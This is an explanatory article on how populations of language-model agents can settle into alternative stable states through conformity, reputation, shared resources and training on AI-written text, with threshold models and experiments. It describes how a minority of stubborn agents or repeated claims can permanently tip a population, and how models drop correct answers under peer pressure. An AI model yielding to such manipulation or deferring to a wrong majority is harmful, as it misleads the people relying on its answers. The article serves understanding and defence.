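# Feedback mechanisms that could give AI agent populations alternative stable states

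## What does it mean for a population of AI agents to have two stable states?

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model, a system trained to continue text, to choose actions based on a description of its situation. It might answer a question, send a message, edit a file or buy something. Companies and private users increasingly run agents in groups, where one agent's actions become part of the situation described to the others. A population of agents has two stable states if it can settle into either of two patterns of behaviour under the same conditions, and returns to its current pattern after a small disturbance. Which pattern it is in depends on its history.

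### How agents affect one another

Agents influence each other most directly by reading each other's answers, in a shared conversation or in a list of who supports what. They can also rate each other, and the ratings then influence whom other agents read or deal with. They may share a limited resource, such as computing time, a budget or the attention of human reviewers. The slowest influence is through training, when developers train later models on text that agents have left on the web. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated from a sample of 5.1 million pages that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025.

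Moltbook, a Reddit-style discussion site for AI agents only, combines several of these routes. It opened in January 2026, and its agents post, comment and vote. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) covers about 185,000 active agents with over 4 million posts and 19 million comments, and acknowledges a debate over how many of the accounts have humans behind them. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), the agents also work elsewhere as personal assistants and coding tools, so habits they pick up on the site could in principle spread to that work.

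Contact doesn't guarantee influence, though, and researchers disagree about how much agents on Moltbook influence each other. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found that agents largely ignored community feedback and hardly adapted what they wrote to the agents they talked with. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for one month, reports that agents posted more after receiving many upvotes and converged on the norms of each sub-forum. Some of the conflict may come from comparing how much agents post with what they write, but convergence on norms also concerns content. If Li and colleagues are right, the feedback loops described below would be weak on Moltbook.

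### States, feedback and thresholds

Ten people have a weekly meeting, and they all follow the same rule. Each comes on time if at least six people were on time last week, and otherwise comes late, since nobody likes to wait. The *population state* is the quantity that describes the whole group, which here is the number of punctual people. A *fixed point* is a population state that the rule leaves unchanged. Ten punctual people this week give ten next week, and zero gives zero. Both fixed points are *stable*, meaning that the group returns to them after a small disturbance. If two people in the punctual group oversleep, eight are still on time, so all ten are on time the week after. If two people in the late group come on time, that is still fewer than six, so everyone is late the week after.

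This loop is an example of *self-reinforcing feedback*, in which a change in the population state causes further change in the same direction. It is usually called positive feedback, though the result need not be good. *Negative feedback* counteracts the change, as when a chair complains more loudly the more people come late. Self-reinforcing feedback is not enough to produce two stable states. The loop must also be strong enough to make small deviations grow rather than shrink.

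*Alternative stable states* are two or more states that the same system, under the same conditions, returns to after a small disturbance. *Bistability* is the case of exactly two. A *tipping threshold* lies between them, and the state the group moves toward depends on which side of the threshold it starts. In the meeting, the threshold falls between five and six punctual people. In a large group whose members differ in how much company they want, there is a mixed state at the threshold itself. This state is also a fixed point, so the group would stay there if nothing disturbed it, but it is unstable, like a pencil balanced on its tip, because any deviation from it grows.

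Now suppose that a rail strike delays seven of the ten people for a month. The other three arrive on time in the first week, but in the second week they don't bother to. When the trains run normally again, everyone still comes to the meeting late. This dependence of the present state on past conditions is called *hysteresis*.

Suppose instead that the chair locks the door on the hour. Everyone has a reason to be punctual whatever the others do, so punctuality is the only stable state. The strike still makes seven people late, but afterwards they become punctual again, perhaps slowly, one person a week. This departure from the only stable state is a *transient*. It may last a long time, but it ends without outside help. In the first week or two after the strike, an observer could easily confuse this meeting with one that has two stable states.

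Transients can last a very long time. Hastings, Abbott and colleagues (2018), in *Transient phenomena in ecology*, describe animal populations that look settled for dozens of generations and then change abruptly with no change in conditions, including vole populations that switched between cyclic and non-cyclic behaviour over about 30 years. History can also leave differences that look like alternative stable states but aren't. Fukami and Nakajima (2011), in *Community assembly*, simulated plots of land on which the same 30 plant species arrived in different orders. After 60 generations, the plots had not settled and still differed according to which species had arrived first. Such differences faded only gradually even in a version of the model with a single stable state. Fukami and Nakajima call such temporary differences "alternative transient states". All the plots had settled by generation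 1,600, so telling these states apart from alternative stable states by observation alone could take a very long time.

### The same two cases with agents

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, produced both outcomes with language-model agents. They gave fifty agents, all running on Google's Gemma 3 27B model, a choice between two opposed positions. At each step they picked one agent at random, showed it which position every other agent held, and asked which position it wanted to support. They then added stubborn agents, which never change their position, and later removed them.

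In two runs with the same model, whether the population had a second stable state depended on the topic. When the fifty ordinary agents chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", adding 35 stubborn agents reversed the group's position, and it stayed reversed after the stubborn agents were removed. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, 225 stubborn agents were added, more than four for each ordinary one. The group shifted while they were present but returned to its earlier position after they left.

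The flipped state is not perfectly stable, because each agent's answer is partly random. In a group of fifty, a long enough run of unlikely answers could carry the population back across the threshold. De Marzo and colleagues call the flipped state metastable, a term from physics for a state that lasts very long without being the system's most stable one.

*Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) describes a second experiment, which used smaller models and had thirty agents consider claims about the next day's temperature in Boston. The researchers raised the share of permanent believers until the other agents adopted the claim, then lowered it to zero, and all the agents still agreed. This is somewhat less clear evidence of a population effect, because the prompt stated that each believer already held the belief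 and asked whether to maintain or abandon it. Part of the persistence may therefore come from each agent's own tendency to keep a belief rather than from its peers.

The number of stable states can also change with the conditions. In *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), 20 agents faced a pull towards a set target and a competing reward elsewhere. When the pull towards the target was stronger, all 20 ended up on it in every measured round. When the reward was much stronger, they gathered at or near the reward. The population became bistable only when the two were about equal, meaning that the agents always gathered, but not always in the same place.

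### Why the difference matters

The idea of alternative stable states comes from ecology. According to *Alternative stable states in ecology* (Beisner et al., 2003), Richard Lewontin argued in 1969 that a community of species can have several stable compositions in the same environment, so a community that recovers from small disturbances may not recover from large ones. In 1977, Robert May used the idea to describe what happens when the environment changes. Beisner et al. illustrate both cases with a ball in a landscape with two valleys. A large disturbance pushes the ball over the hill into the other valley, while a change in the environment reshapes the ground until the ball rolls there.

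Shallow lakes show why a system with two stable states can be hard to repair. As fertiliser and sewage add nutrients, the water stays clear up to a critical level, then turns murky and the underwater plants disappear. Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2001) report in *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* that clear water often returns only at nutrient levels substantially lower than the level at which it was lost, because the plants that kept it clear are gone. But if the nutrient level isn't too high, a temporary, drastic reduction of the fish, which stir up sediment and eat the small animals that graze on algae, can restore clear water permanently. A lake's managers can therefore cut nutrients well below the level at which the water turned murky, or cut them less and temporarily reduce the fish. Scheffer and colleagues also acknowledge that the first field examples drew strong criticism,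 and that such shifts were easier to demonstrate in models than in nature.

The operator of an agent population faces the same choice of remedy after an incident. If the change is transient, the operator can remove its cause, such as manipulative accounts or a faulty instruction, and wait for the population to recover. If the population has moved to another stable state, removing the cause won't bring it back. The operator then has to either push it back across the threshold, perhaps by temporarily adding agents that hold the old position, or change the conditions until the unwanted state is no longer stable, perhaps by no longer showing agents each other's answers.

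### Where a population's past is stored

Suppose two populations of agents work under identical conditions today and behave differently only because of something that happened to one of them last month. That event can affect behavior now only through a difference that still exists between the populations, and anyone who proposes that a change will last has to say what that difference is. There are five candidates in agent populations, and they vary greatly in how quickly someone can reset them.

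The agents' current choices are the least obvious record of a population's past. In De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, no agent remembered anything, not even its own last answer, and no model weights changed. The list of current positions was the only record of the past. Replacing the agents one at a time would have no effect, because every update already amounts to asking a new agent that reads the same list. An operator who controls all the agents can erase this record within minutes by asking every agent again without the list. Starting from an even split, the fifty agents consistently drifted back to the position they had favoured before the stubborn agents arrived.

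Shared records are the posts, logs, documents and notes that agents consult later. An operator who controls all of them in one place can delete them in minutes. Once agents have copied them into private notes or onto other sites, deletion takes much longer and may be impossible. Li and colleagues found that influence on Moltbook was short-lived, with no lasting leaders, and attribute this to the lack of a shared social memory. That explanation is plausible, but they only observed the site and did not test whether leaders would last if such a memory were added.

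Reputation scores condense many past ratings into one number. Moltbook's score, karma, is cumulative, and *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports a moderate correlation of 0.43 between an agent's karma and its number of followers. A site's operator can reset every score to zero at once, but this would discard any honest information the scores held, and the follower lists would still reflect the same past. Without a reset, a cumulative score falls slowly. An agent with 1,000 points that starts losing ten a day would take 100 days to reach zero.

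The level of a resource stock reflects how much agents have already taken, and it resets only when the stock is refilled. An hourly computing quota refills within the hour, and an operator can top up a budget the same day. A stock that regrows from what is left may need years, and after complete exhaustion it won't recover unless someone restocks it.

Model weights, the numbers a model learns during training, are usually the slowest to reset. A developer who kept an earlier version can restore it within hours or days, but training a new model on cleaned data takes weeks or months. Even then, text that earlier models generated stays on the web, and whoever collects the next training set will have to filter it out.

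### Five candidate feedbacks

Each of the following loops could, if it is strong enough, hold a population in a second stable state:

- In imitation and herding, an agent that sees most others holding a position becomes more likely to take it, which enlarges the majority that the next agent sees.
- Where many separately deployed agents run on one *base model*, the same trained model underneath, they tend to react alike, so that whatever sways one of them may sway most of them, and their agreement then weighs on the rest.
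- With reputation, agents prefer partners with high scores, and those dealings earn the same partners further good ratings.
- When a shared resource runs low, agents may hurry to take what remains, and a smaller stock regrows more slowly.
- When developers train models on text that other models wrote, the new models pick up its habits and add more text of the same kind to the pool for the next round.

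## When is a self-reinforcing loop strong enough?

An experimenter can use single agents, rather than a whole population, to test whether a loop is strong enough to make small deviations grow. The experimenter cuts the loop, shows each agent a made-up population state, and records what it does.

### Cutting the loop

Suppose agents choose between options A and B after seeing how many others hold each, and their choices become what the next agents see. To break this loop, an experimenter shows an agent an invented list in which 30% of the others hold A, asks it to choose, and repeats this many times. If agents pick A only 20% of the time, a population in which 30% hold A will move towards 20%. Repeating the test for every share from 0% to 100% gives the *response curve*, which plots how often agents choose A against the share of A they were shown.

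The line "next state equals present state" runs diagonally across the same plot. Where the curve crosses this diagonal, agents reproduce the state they see, so the crossing is a fixed point. Elsewhere, the population state rises if the curve is above the diagonal and falls if it is below. The slope of the curve at a crossing is the *gain*. With a gain of 0.5, a deviation of ten percentage points shrinks to five. With a gain of 2, the same deviation grows to twenty. A crossing is therefore stable if its gain is below 1 and unstable if above 1.

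The test is then to count how many times the curve crosses the diagonal. If it crosses once, from above to below, there is one stable state. If it crosses three times, first dropping below the diagonal, then climbing back above it and dropping below again, the outer two crossings are stable states and the middle one is the tipping threshold.

Biologists use the same method to study signalling inside cells. *Monotone and near-monotone network structure (part II)* (Sontag, 2019) describes how to hold a system's input constant, wait for the output to settle, and read the stable states of the closed loop off the plot of output against input. The method works without the internal equations, which are often poorly known, as long as two conditions hold (along with some technical ones). The response must be monotone, which for agents means that seeing more support for A never makes them less likely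 to choose A. Each input must also lead to a single settled response, regardless of what came before.

The second condition can fail for agents with memory. If an agent tends to stick to its last answer, its response to the same list depends on that answer, so there is no single curve to plot. The Boston temperature experiment may have had this problem because its prompts reminded believers of their belief.

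The simple version of the test also assumes that all agents see the state of the whole population. *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping* (2019) instead has agents respond to their contacts in a network. The estimated curve still gave either one stable state or two stable states separated by an unstable one, so the test seems to work in at least some cases where agents can't see the whole population.

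### Why positive feedback is not enough

In 1981 René Thomas conjectured that a system can have several steady states only if it contains a positive, or self-reinforcing, loop. Soulé proved this in general in *Graphic requirements for multistationarity* (2003). A loop's sign is the product of the signs of its links, so two negative links make a positive loop. Two groups of agents that crowd each other out of a forum therefore form a self-reinforcing loop, even though neither encourages the other.

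Under Thomas's rule, a population can't have two stable states unless it contains a self-reinforcing loop. But having such a loop doesn't guarantee two stable states. *Differential and graphical approaches to multistability theory for chemical reaction networks* (2007) points out that the rule gives no information about when a self-reinforcing loop is sufficient, and Soulé adds in *Mathematical approaches to differentiation and gene regulation* that the outcome depends on the strength of the interactions.

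The shape of the response matters too. Suppose agents pick up a verbal habit from each other, at a rate proportional to the share x of agents who already have it, and drop it at a constant rate. Suppose also that picking it up would be five times as fast as dropping it if everyone else had the habit. If an experimenter holds the visible share at x, the share of agents with the habit settles at

5x / (5x + 1).

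This curve is concave, so it is steepest at the start and then flattens. Its slope at zero is 5, so even a tiny share of users grows. It crosses the diagonal again at 80%, which is the only stable state. Because the habit-free state is unstable, the habit can spread from one agent to most of the population. This sudden spread would look like tipping to an observer, even though the population never left a stable state. If agents dropped the habit faster than they picked it up, it would die out from any starting point, and there would again be only one stable state.

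Ferrell and Xiong (2001), in *Bistability in cell signaling*, found the same thing in a model of a protein that activates itself. With strong proportional feedback, about 92% of the protein ended up active, and a single active molecule was enough to push the system out of its "off" state. Weaker feedback made the off state stable but eliminated the "on" state. One of their ways to make both states stable is to have the feedback grow more than proportionally.

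For the agents, this could mean that one encounter with the habit isn't enough and they need two. The rate of picking it up is then proportional to x², and the settled share is

5x² / (5x² + 1).

This curve is S-shaped. It starts nearly flat because few agents meet the habit twice, then steepens, then flattens again. It crosses the diagonal at 0%, 28% and 72%, with gains of 0, 1.45 and 0.55. A habit that starts among 20% of the agents now dies out, while one that starts among 35% spreads to 72%. The ratio between the two speeds is still five, so only the shape has changed.

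An S-shape doesn't guarantee two stable states either. If the five in the last formula is replaced with a three, the curve stays below the diagonal everywhere except at zero. It rises above the diagonal only if the ratio exceeds four. *Detection of multistability, bifurcations, and hysteresis* (Angeli, Ferrell and Sontag, 2004) proves more generally that a system whose response is monotone and S-shaped when the feedback is blocked is bistable for some range of feedback strengths. A particular system may lie outside that range.

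Wilhelm (2009) argues in *The smallest chemical reaction system with bistability* that bistability also requires something to prevent unlimited growth. A share of agents meets this requirement automatically because it can't exceed 100%. The number of messages agents send has no built-in limit, so a second stable state in message volume would need one, such as a cap on the rate of posting.

### Thresholds that differ between agents

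An S-shaped curve can also arise when every individual follows an all-or-nothing rule. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gave each person in a crowd a threshold, the share of others who must join a riot before that person does. If r(t) is the share rioting now and F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is at most x, then

r(t+1) = F[r(t)].

F is the response curve. Granovetter found the outcome by the same graphical method, following the curve to the point where it first crosses the diagonal.

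Granovetter's best-known example has 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by another with threshold 2, the riot stops at one person, although the two crowds are almost identical. In the first crowd, the response curve runs exactly one person above the diagonal until everyone is rioting, so a change of one person is enough to make the two touch. Granovetter concluded that it is hazardous to infer what individuals are like from what the group did. The same caution applies to a population of agents, because a sudden change in its behaviour may reflect a tiny change in its make-up.

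When most thresholds are near the middle, F is S-shaped, and it gets steeper as the thresholds become more alike. For a bell curve centred on 50%, the gain at the middle is about 2 if the standard deviation is 20 percentage points and about 4 if it is 10. If the standard deviation is above about 40 points, the gain is below 1 and there is only one stable state. The weekly meeting was the extreme case because all ten people had the same threshold, which made the curve a single step. Mixing agents that run on different models averages their response curves, which may make the combined curve flatter.

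Ishikawa and Fontanari (2026), in *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*, worked out what happens when some people, the instigators, act regardless of the others. In one of their cases, the share of people willing to act once a share x is acting is F(x) = 3x² − 2x³. Without instigators, this curve crosses the diagonal at 0, one half and 1, with a gain of 1.5 at the middle crossing. A share s of instigators lifts the curve to s + (1 − s)F(x). If 10% are instigators, the movement stalls at 17% of the population, below the tipping threshold of 33%. As the share of instigators rises, the stalling point and the threshold move closer together, and they merge at 25% when the share reaches one ninth, or 11.1%. Just above that share, everyone joins, so increasing the instigators from 10% to 12% raises the final turnout from 17% to 100%.

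In this version, agents never leave the movement, so removing the instigators later would have no effect, whatever the shape of the curve. If agents decide afresh each time, as De Marzo and colleagues' agents did, the same curve also determines whether they leave.

### The standard model of conformity and bias

For two opinions, a convenient measure of the population state is the balance m, the share holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. It runs from −1 to 1. The standard model, which comes from the physics of magnets, has fixed points where

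m = tanh[β(m + h)].

The function tanh (hyperbolic tangent) is S-shaped and also runs from −1 to 1. The number β measures conformity, or how sharply an agent responds to the majority it sees. At β = 0, agents choose at random. The number h measures bias. When h is positive, agents lean towards the first opinion. A bias of 0.1 has the same effect on an agent as adding 0.1 to the balance it sees.

The right-hand side is the response curve. De Marzo and colleagues measured it by estimating the probability that an agent picks the first opinion at each balance m. In this model, that probability is ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}. The formula fitted almost all of their combinations of nine language models and 100 pairs of opinions, and many of these combinations had values of β and h that allow two stable states.

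At a crossing, the gain is β(1 − m²). For β = 2 and h = 0.1 there are three crossings:

| Balance m | Share holding the first opinion | Gain | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 99% | 0.11 | stable |
| −0.20 | 40% | 1.92 | tipping threshold |
| −0.93 | 3% | 0.27 | stable |

These agents lean slightly towards the first opinion, and when they start evenly split, almost all of them end up holding it. But if fewer than 40% hold it at the start, the group settles with only about 3% holding it.

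As h grows, the curve shifts to the left, and the two lower crossings approach each other, merge and disappear. The boundary is the value of h at which the curve just touches the diagonal there. At that point the gain is exactly 1, so

β(1 − m²) = 1, which gives m = −√(1 − 1/β).

The point must also be a fixed point. Applying artanh, the inverse of tanh, to both sides of the model gives artanh(m) = β(m + h), or h = artanh(m)/β − m. Inserting the value of m and allowing for a bias in either direction gives the boundary:

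|h| = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β)·artanh√(1 − 1/β).

There are two stable states if β is above 1 and the bias is smaller than this value. If β is 1 or less, the curve is nowhere steeper than the diagonal, so there is only one stable state whatever the bias. The boundary is 0.02 at β = 1.1, 0.14 at β = 1.5, 0.27 at β = 2 and 0.43 at β = 3. The more strongly agents conform, the stronger the bias that an opposing majority can override. But a bias of 1 or more outweighs even unanimous opposition. *Dynamics of feedback Ising model* (Ma, Sudakow and colleagues, 2025), which derives the same boundary for magnets, shows that such a bias leaves a single stable state at any β.

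### How a transient imitates a stable state

Just past the boundary, the second stable state is gone, but the population still slows down where it used to be. If agents update one at a time in random order and the population is large, the balance changes according to

dm/dt = −m + tanh[β(m + h)],

with time t counted in updates per agent. The speed is simply the vertical gap between the response curve and the diagonal. Just past the boundary there is a place where this gap is very small, and the population has to squeeze through it.

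Write h_c for the boundary value and x for the distance from the point where the curve would just touch the diagonal. Near that point, the speed is approximately

dx/dt = (h − h_c) + β√(1 − 1/β)·x².

Adding up the time spent at each x gives a passage time of about

π / √(β√(1 − 1/β)·(h − h_c)).

For β = 2, where h_c is 0.266, this time is about 14 updates per agent at h = 0.30 and about 44 at h = 0.27. A population of fifty would need about 700 and 2,200 model calls, respectively. The time doubles when the distance between h and h_c is cut to a quarter.

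In the slower case, between 7% and 22% of agents hold the first opinion for roughly 35 of the 44 updates. An observer who stopped after twenty updates would probably report a stable majority for the second opinion. That report would be correct at h = 0.26, just on the other side of the boundary, where the share holding the first opinion would stay at about 11% until something disturbed it.

The response curve can in principle separate these cases without waiting, but it takes many measurements near the boundary. For β = 2 and h = 0.30, agents who see 14.6% support for the first opinion pick it 16.4% of the time. Telling those two numbers apart at two standard errors takes about 1,800 queries at that point. At h = 0.27, it takes about 160,000. Fitting a smooth curve through answers at many different balances takes far fewer queries, but the conclusion then depends on the curve having the assumed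 shape.

### How many independent agents remove the second state

Suppose a share r of the population decides without looking at the others. In the symmetric case, there is no bias and these independent agents split evenly between the two opinions. Their contributions to the balance cancel, so only the remaining 1 − r responds to what it sees:

next m = (1 − r)·tanh(βm).

The gain at the even split falls from β to (1 − r)β. Two stable states need a gain above 1 there, so they vanish once

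r exceeds 1 − 1/gain,

where the gain is the value without independent agents. With a gain of 1.25, an independent share of 20% is enough. With a gain of 2 it takes half the population, and with a gain of 5 it takes 80%. A few independent agents can therefore prevent a second stable state only where the loop is barely strong enough to produce one.

Independent agents who all hold the same opinion also shift the curve towards their side. De Marzo and colleagues used such stubborn agents in their experiments and derived how many it takes to remove a stable state. For β = 2 and h = 0.1, their equations give about 11 stubborn supporters of the first opinion per 100 ordinary agents to dislodge a majority for the second. Dislodging a majority for the first opinion takes about 28 stubborn opponents per 100, because they have to work against the bias. The stubborn agents then make up 10% and 22%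 of all agents, far below the 50% needed in the symmetric case.

The formula 1 − 1/gain still holds for them if the gain is the ordinary agents' gain at the point where the stable state disappears. Ishikawa and Fontanari obtain the same expression for the critical share of instigators, where the gain is the slope of the threshold distribution. In this example, though, removing the stubborn agents after the flip doesn't reverse it, because the ordinary agents have two stable states on their own.

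### Slow counter-pressure and chance

Negative feedback that acts quickly weakens a self-reinforcing loop. For example, a site that automatically displays every majority as half its real size effectively halves β, which also halves the gain at an even split.

Slow negative feedback can instead make the group switch back and forth between opinions. Suppose the site's operator gradually promotes whichever opinion is in the minority. With β = 2 and the first opinion dominant, the promotion pushes h down. The first opinion stays dominant until h passes −0.27, when the group flips to the second. The operator then pushes h up until it passes 0.27, and the group flips back. *Detection of biological switches using the method of Gröebner bases* notes that adding negative feedback to positive feedback can turn bistability into oscillation in this way. If the promotion levels off before h reaches the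 boundary, the dominant opinion stays the same.

If an experimenter measured this population's response curve in one afternoon, they would find three crossings, because h would barely change in that time. Each state would also survive small disturbances for a while. The test's result therefore holds only over periods in which slower feedbacks have little effect.

A run of unlikely answers can also flip the population by chance. Ma and colleagues show that the expected wait for such a flip grows exponentially with the number of agents. For β = 2 and h = 0.1, going from 50 agents to 100 multiplies the time a group spends in its less favoured state by roughly 2,600. Close to the boundary, the multiplier is much smaller, and even a fairly large group may switch on its own.

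## Can conformity hold agents in a position they would not choose alone?

Conformity could do this in experiments by De Marzo and colleagues. Most of their combinations of language model and opinion pair allowed two stable states, and in one of these, nearly all agents hold the opinion they lean against. But these agents saw only a list of opinions and did little or no reasoning. Conformity looks weaker in some other settings, particularly where an agent can check the answer for itself.

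### What the agents saw

The list an agent received showed each of the other 49 agents' opinions next to a random two-character name. The prompt included no reward for agreeing and no arguments for either side. The researchers drew new names and reshuffled the list every time, so neither the order nor a familiar name could favour one opinion.

Most of the 100 pairs were political, such as open or closed borders, and six were matters of taste, such as pizza or pasta. Seven of the nine models have downloadable weights: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, Qwen2.5 14B and 32B, and Qwen3 14B and 32B (the last number is the size in billions of parameters). The other two were small commercial models, gemini-2.5-flash-lite and gpt-5-mini, which the paper mostly calls Gemini and ChatGPT. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning in the Gemini model and set it to the lowest level in gpt-5-mini.

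The fitted conformity β and bias h put more than 60% of the pairs in the bistable region for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for gemini-2.5-flash-lite and about 30% for gpt-5-mini.

How strong a preference can conformity override? The boundary from the standard model gives the largest bias that still leaves room for a second state. The bias also determines how often an agent picks its preferred opinion when its peers are evenly split, which is easier to interpret:

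| Conformity β | Largest bias that allows a second state | Choice of preferred opinion at an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.14 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 74% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 93% |

At β = 3, agents that choose an opinion 93% of the time when their peers are evenly split can still get stuck in a population that holds the opposite one. So strong enough conformity can override more than a mild preference. But the counts above include pairs on which a model has hardly any preference, and for those pairs it doesn't mean much to call the less favoured state "misaligned", as the researchers do.

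### Three checks with whole populations

The fits describe individual answers, so the researchers also tested whether groups behave as the curves predict. They started groups of Gemma 3 27B agents from seven splits of opinion, with 25 runs each. When half the agents supported "gender self-identification" and half "biological sex classification", the group always moved to self-identification. When only 30% started with self-identification, some runs went each way, and at 10% nearly all ended up with biological sex classification. Groups choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels returned to renewable energy from every start. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B agents also returned to their preferred position from every start, even on the gender pair, so whether a second stable state exists depends on the model as well as the topic.

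A broader version of this check covered 20 random pairs for each of the nine models, with ten runs per pair. Each run started at a balance of 0.9 against the bias, so about 95% of agents held the less favoured opinion. The runs generally stayed there if the fitted β and h put the pair inside the bistable region, and returned to the favoured opinion otherwise. I find this check the most convincing because it covers all nine models and the prediction didn't use the group runs.

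The second check was the experiment with stubborn agents described earlier. On the gender pair, the 35 stubborn agents that permanently tipped the group made up only 41% of the enlarged group. They didn't need a majority because each ordinary agent that switched added to the opposition the next one saw. By the time the stubborn agents left, the ordinary agents' influence on each other was enough to maintain the new position. On the energy pair, the 225 stubborn agents made up 82% of the enlarged group. After they left, each agent saw only its 49 ordinary peers, whose support for non-renewable energy was too weak to outweigh the bias. The fitted curve for this pair crosses the diagonal only once, so if it is right, a longer or larger intervention would have failed too.

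In the third check, the researchers gradually changed the number of stubborn agents from 30 on one side, through zero, to 30 on the other, and then back. On the gender pair, the group kept its current opinion well past the midpoint and then jumped, in both directions. The group could therefore hold either opinion with the same number of stubborn agents, depending on where the sweep had started. Across models and pairs, the jumps clustered around the predicted thresholds. The researchers waited for only 50 updates after each change, about one per agent, which may be too few near a threshold.

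### What the list leaves out

The bias h describes what agents choose when they see a list of peers who are evenly divided, which may differ from what they would choose with no peers in view. The experiments therefore show only that conformity can hold a group in a position it would not reach from an even split.

The prompt's wording also matters. De Marzo and colleagues tried five versions of the prompt on three models and three pairs, and the curve stayed S-shaped in all of them. But β and h changed enough that a pair could be bistable under one wording and not under another. The 60% for Gemma 3 27B is therefore best read as a rough figure for one prompt.

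It's also unclear how much of the effect is social. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, gave six small open models a question, inserted six lines asserting a wrong answer, and asked again. The models abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers when the lines named no speaker, 57.4% when each line came from a numbered person, and 10.3% when the researchers instead just asked them to double-check. Much apparent deference to peers may be a response to repeated text.

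This makes little difference to whether a second stable state exists, since the loop only requires that more visible support produces more support. But it does matter for defending a population, because hiding the agents' names probably wouldn't weaken the loop, and one agent that posts the same claim six times might have as much influence as six agents. In Hu and Qu's tests, repeating one line could be more persuasive than adding distinct speakers.

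### When agents see only their neighbours

Agents in a large deployment will rarely see everyone else's opinion. In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, De Nobili (2026) placed agents on a square grid where each saw only its four nearest neighbours. Each agent was in the state "yes" or "no" and was prompted to say which state it would like to have. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4-mini 3.8B and Mistral 7B. At low temperature, which makes a model's output less random, the agents on each grid came close to full agreement.

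That agreement owed little to the neighbours. De Nobili fitted the log-odds of answering "yes" as

2(h̃ + J̃k),

where k is the number of "yes" neighbours minus the number of "no" neighbours, h̃ is the bias and J̃ is the influence of each neighbour. For Llama at the lowest temperature, h̃ was about 2.8 and J̃ about 0.35. An agent surrounded by four "no" neighbours would still answer "yes" 94% of the time. Translated into the standard model, these values give β = 1.4 and h = 2, and a bias above 1 outweighs even unanimous opposition. Neighbours had even less influence in the other two models. De Nobili calls the result "consensus by shared preference", and a group of this kind has no second state to get stuck in.

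These results don't contradict the fifty-agent experiments. All three models on the grid were small, and Llama 3.1 8B was also one of the weaker conformers in the fifty-agent experiments. The bias on the grid was largely a preference for one of two words, which probably isn't much evidence about opinions on immigration or energy. The grid results do show that an observer can't infer conformity from agreement alone.

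Agents that conform strongly can still fail to agree across a network. In the 2026 simulation study *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, agents chose a colour after seeing their neighbours' colours, and some had incentives to prefer different ones. GPT-5.6 Sol followed local majorities strongly, yet on one network the whole group agreed in only 18 of 30 runs. When groups of Mistral Large agents failed to agree, most agents sat among neighbours of their own colour and had no reason to change. Conformity can therefore hold a minority in place without any population-wide majority, and a network may have many such mixed arrangements rather than two stable states.

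The response curve can also depend on how many contacts an agent has. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) had Mistral 7B agents decide whether to share a political post after learning how many of their contacts had shared it. With 2 of 10 contacts sharing, an agent shared at most 1% of the time. With 20 of 100, the same fraction, it shared between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. A curve that ignored the number of contacts mispredicted when posts would take off. Curves measured with 49 visible peers may therefore not apply to an agent that follows five. Agents couldn't withdraw a post, so the experiment shows tipping but can't show whether a population would stay tipped if they could.

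Other studies disagree on how much network structure matters. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) describes simulations with up to 10,000 agents in which a standard measure of connectivity did not explain the outcome. In these simulations, populations of four of the eight models adopted false claims. In naming games, however, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) found that networked populations of most models were easier to tip than fully mixed ones (*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*).

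### When agents can reason or check the answer

Models can conform on questions with correct answers as well as on matters of political opinion. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, told 23 open models that four peers all agreed on a wrong answer. Of the questions they had answered correctly, the models switched to the wrong answer on 22.8% in MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam), 54.8% in GPQA (difficult science questions) and 71.0% in SimpleQA (recall of obscure facts). Conformity was highest where the models had the least chance of checking the answer.

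Adding a one-line reason to the peers' claims raised the MMLU figure by only 2.1 points, and having the peers sound certain lowered it. Letting the model work through the question first helped in subjects such as mathematics and physics, where models kept 7.2 points more of their correct answers and accepted 9.6 points more corrections from peers. It made no clear difference in subjects that depend on recall. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, likewise found that reasoning cut conformity to a wrong majority from 13.3% to 6.7% across 12 open models and nine tasks with correct answers.

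Reasoning may not protect populations on every topic. An agent can't derive whether borders should be open, so on that question reasoning may leave it as dependent on the majority as before. The most direct test would be to repeat the fifty-agent experiments with full reasoning switched on, but nobody seems to have done this.

Real discussions might also strengthen the models' own preferences. According to *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026), agents from some model families moved during deliberation to positions outside the range of their initial opinions. Agents that only averaged their peers' views would have stayed within that range. A strong pull toward a model's own preference would act like a larger bias and could eliminate the second state. It could also create a new consensus that no agent held at the start.

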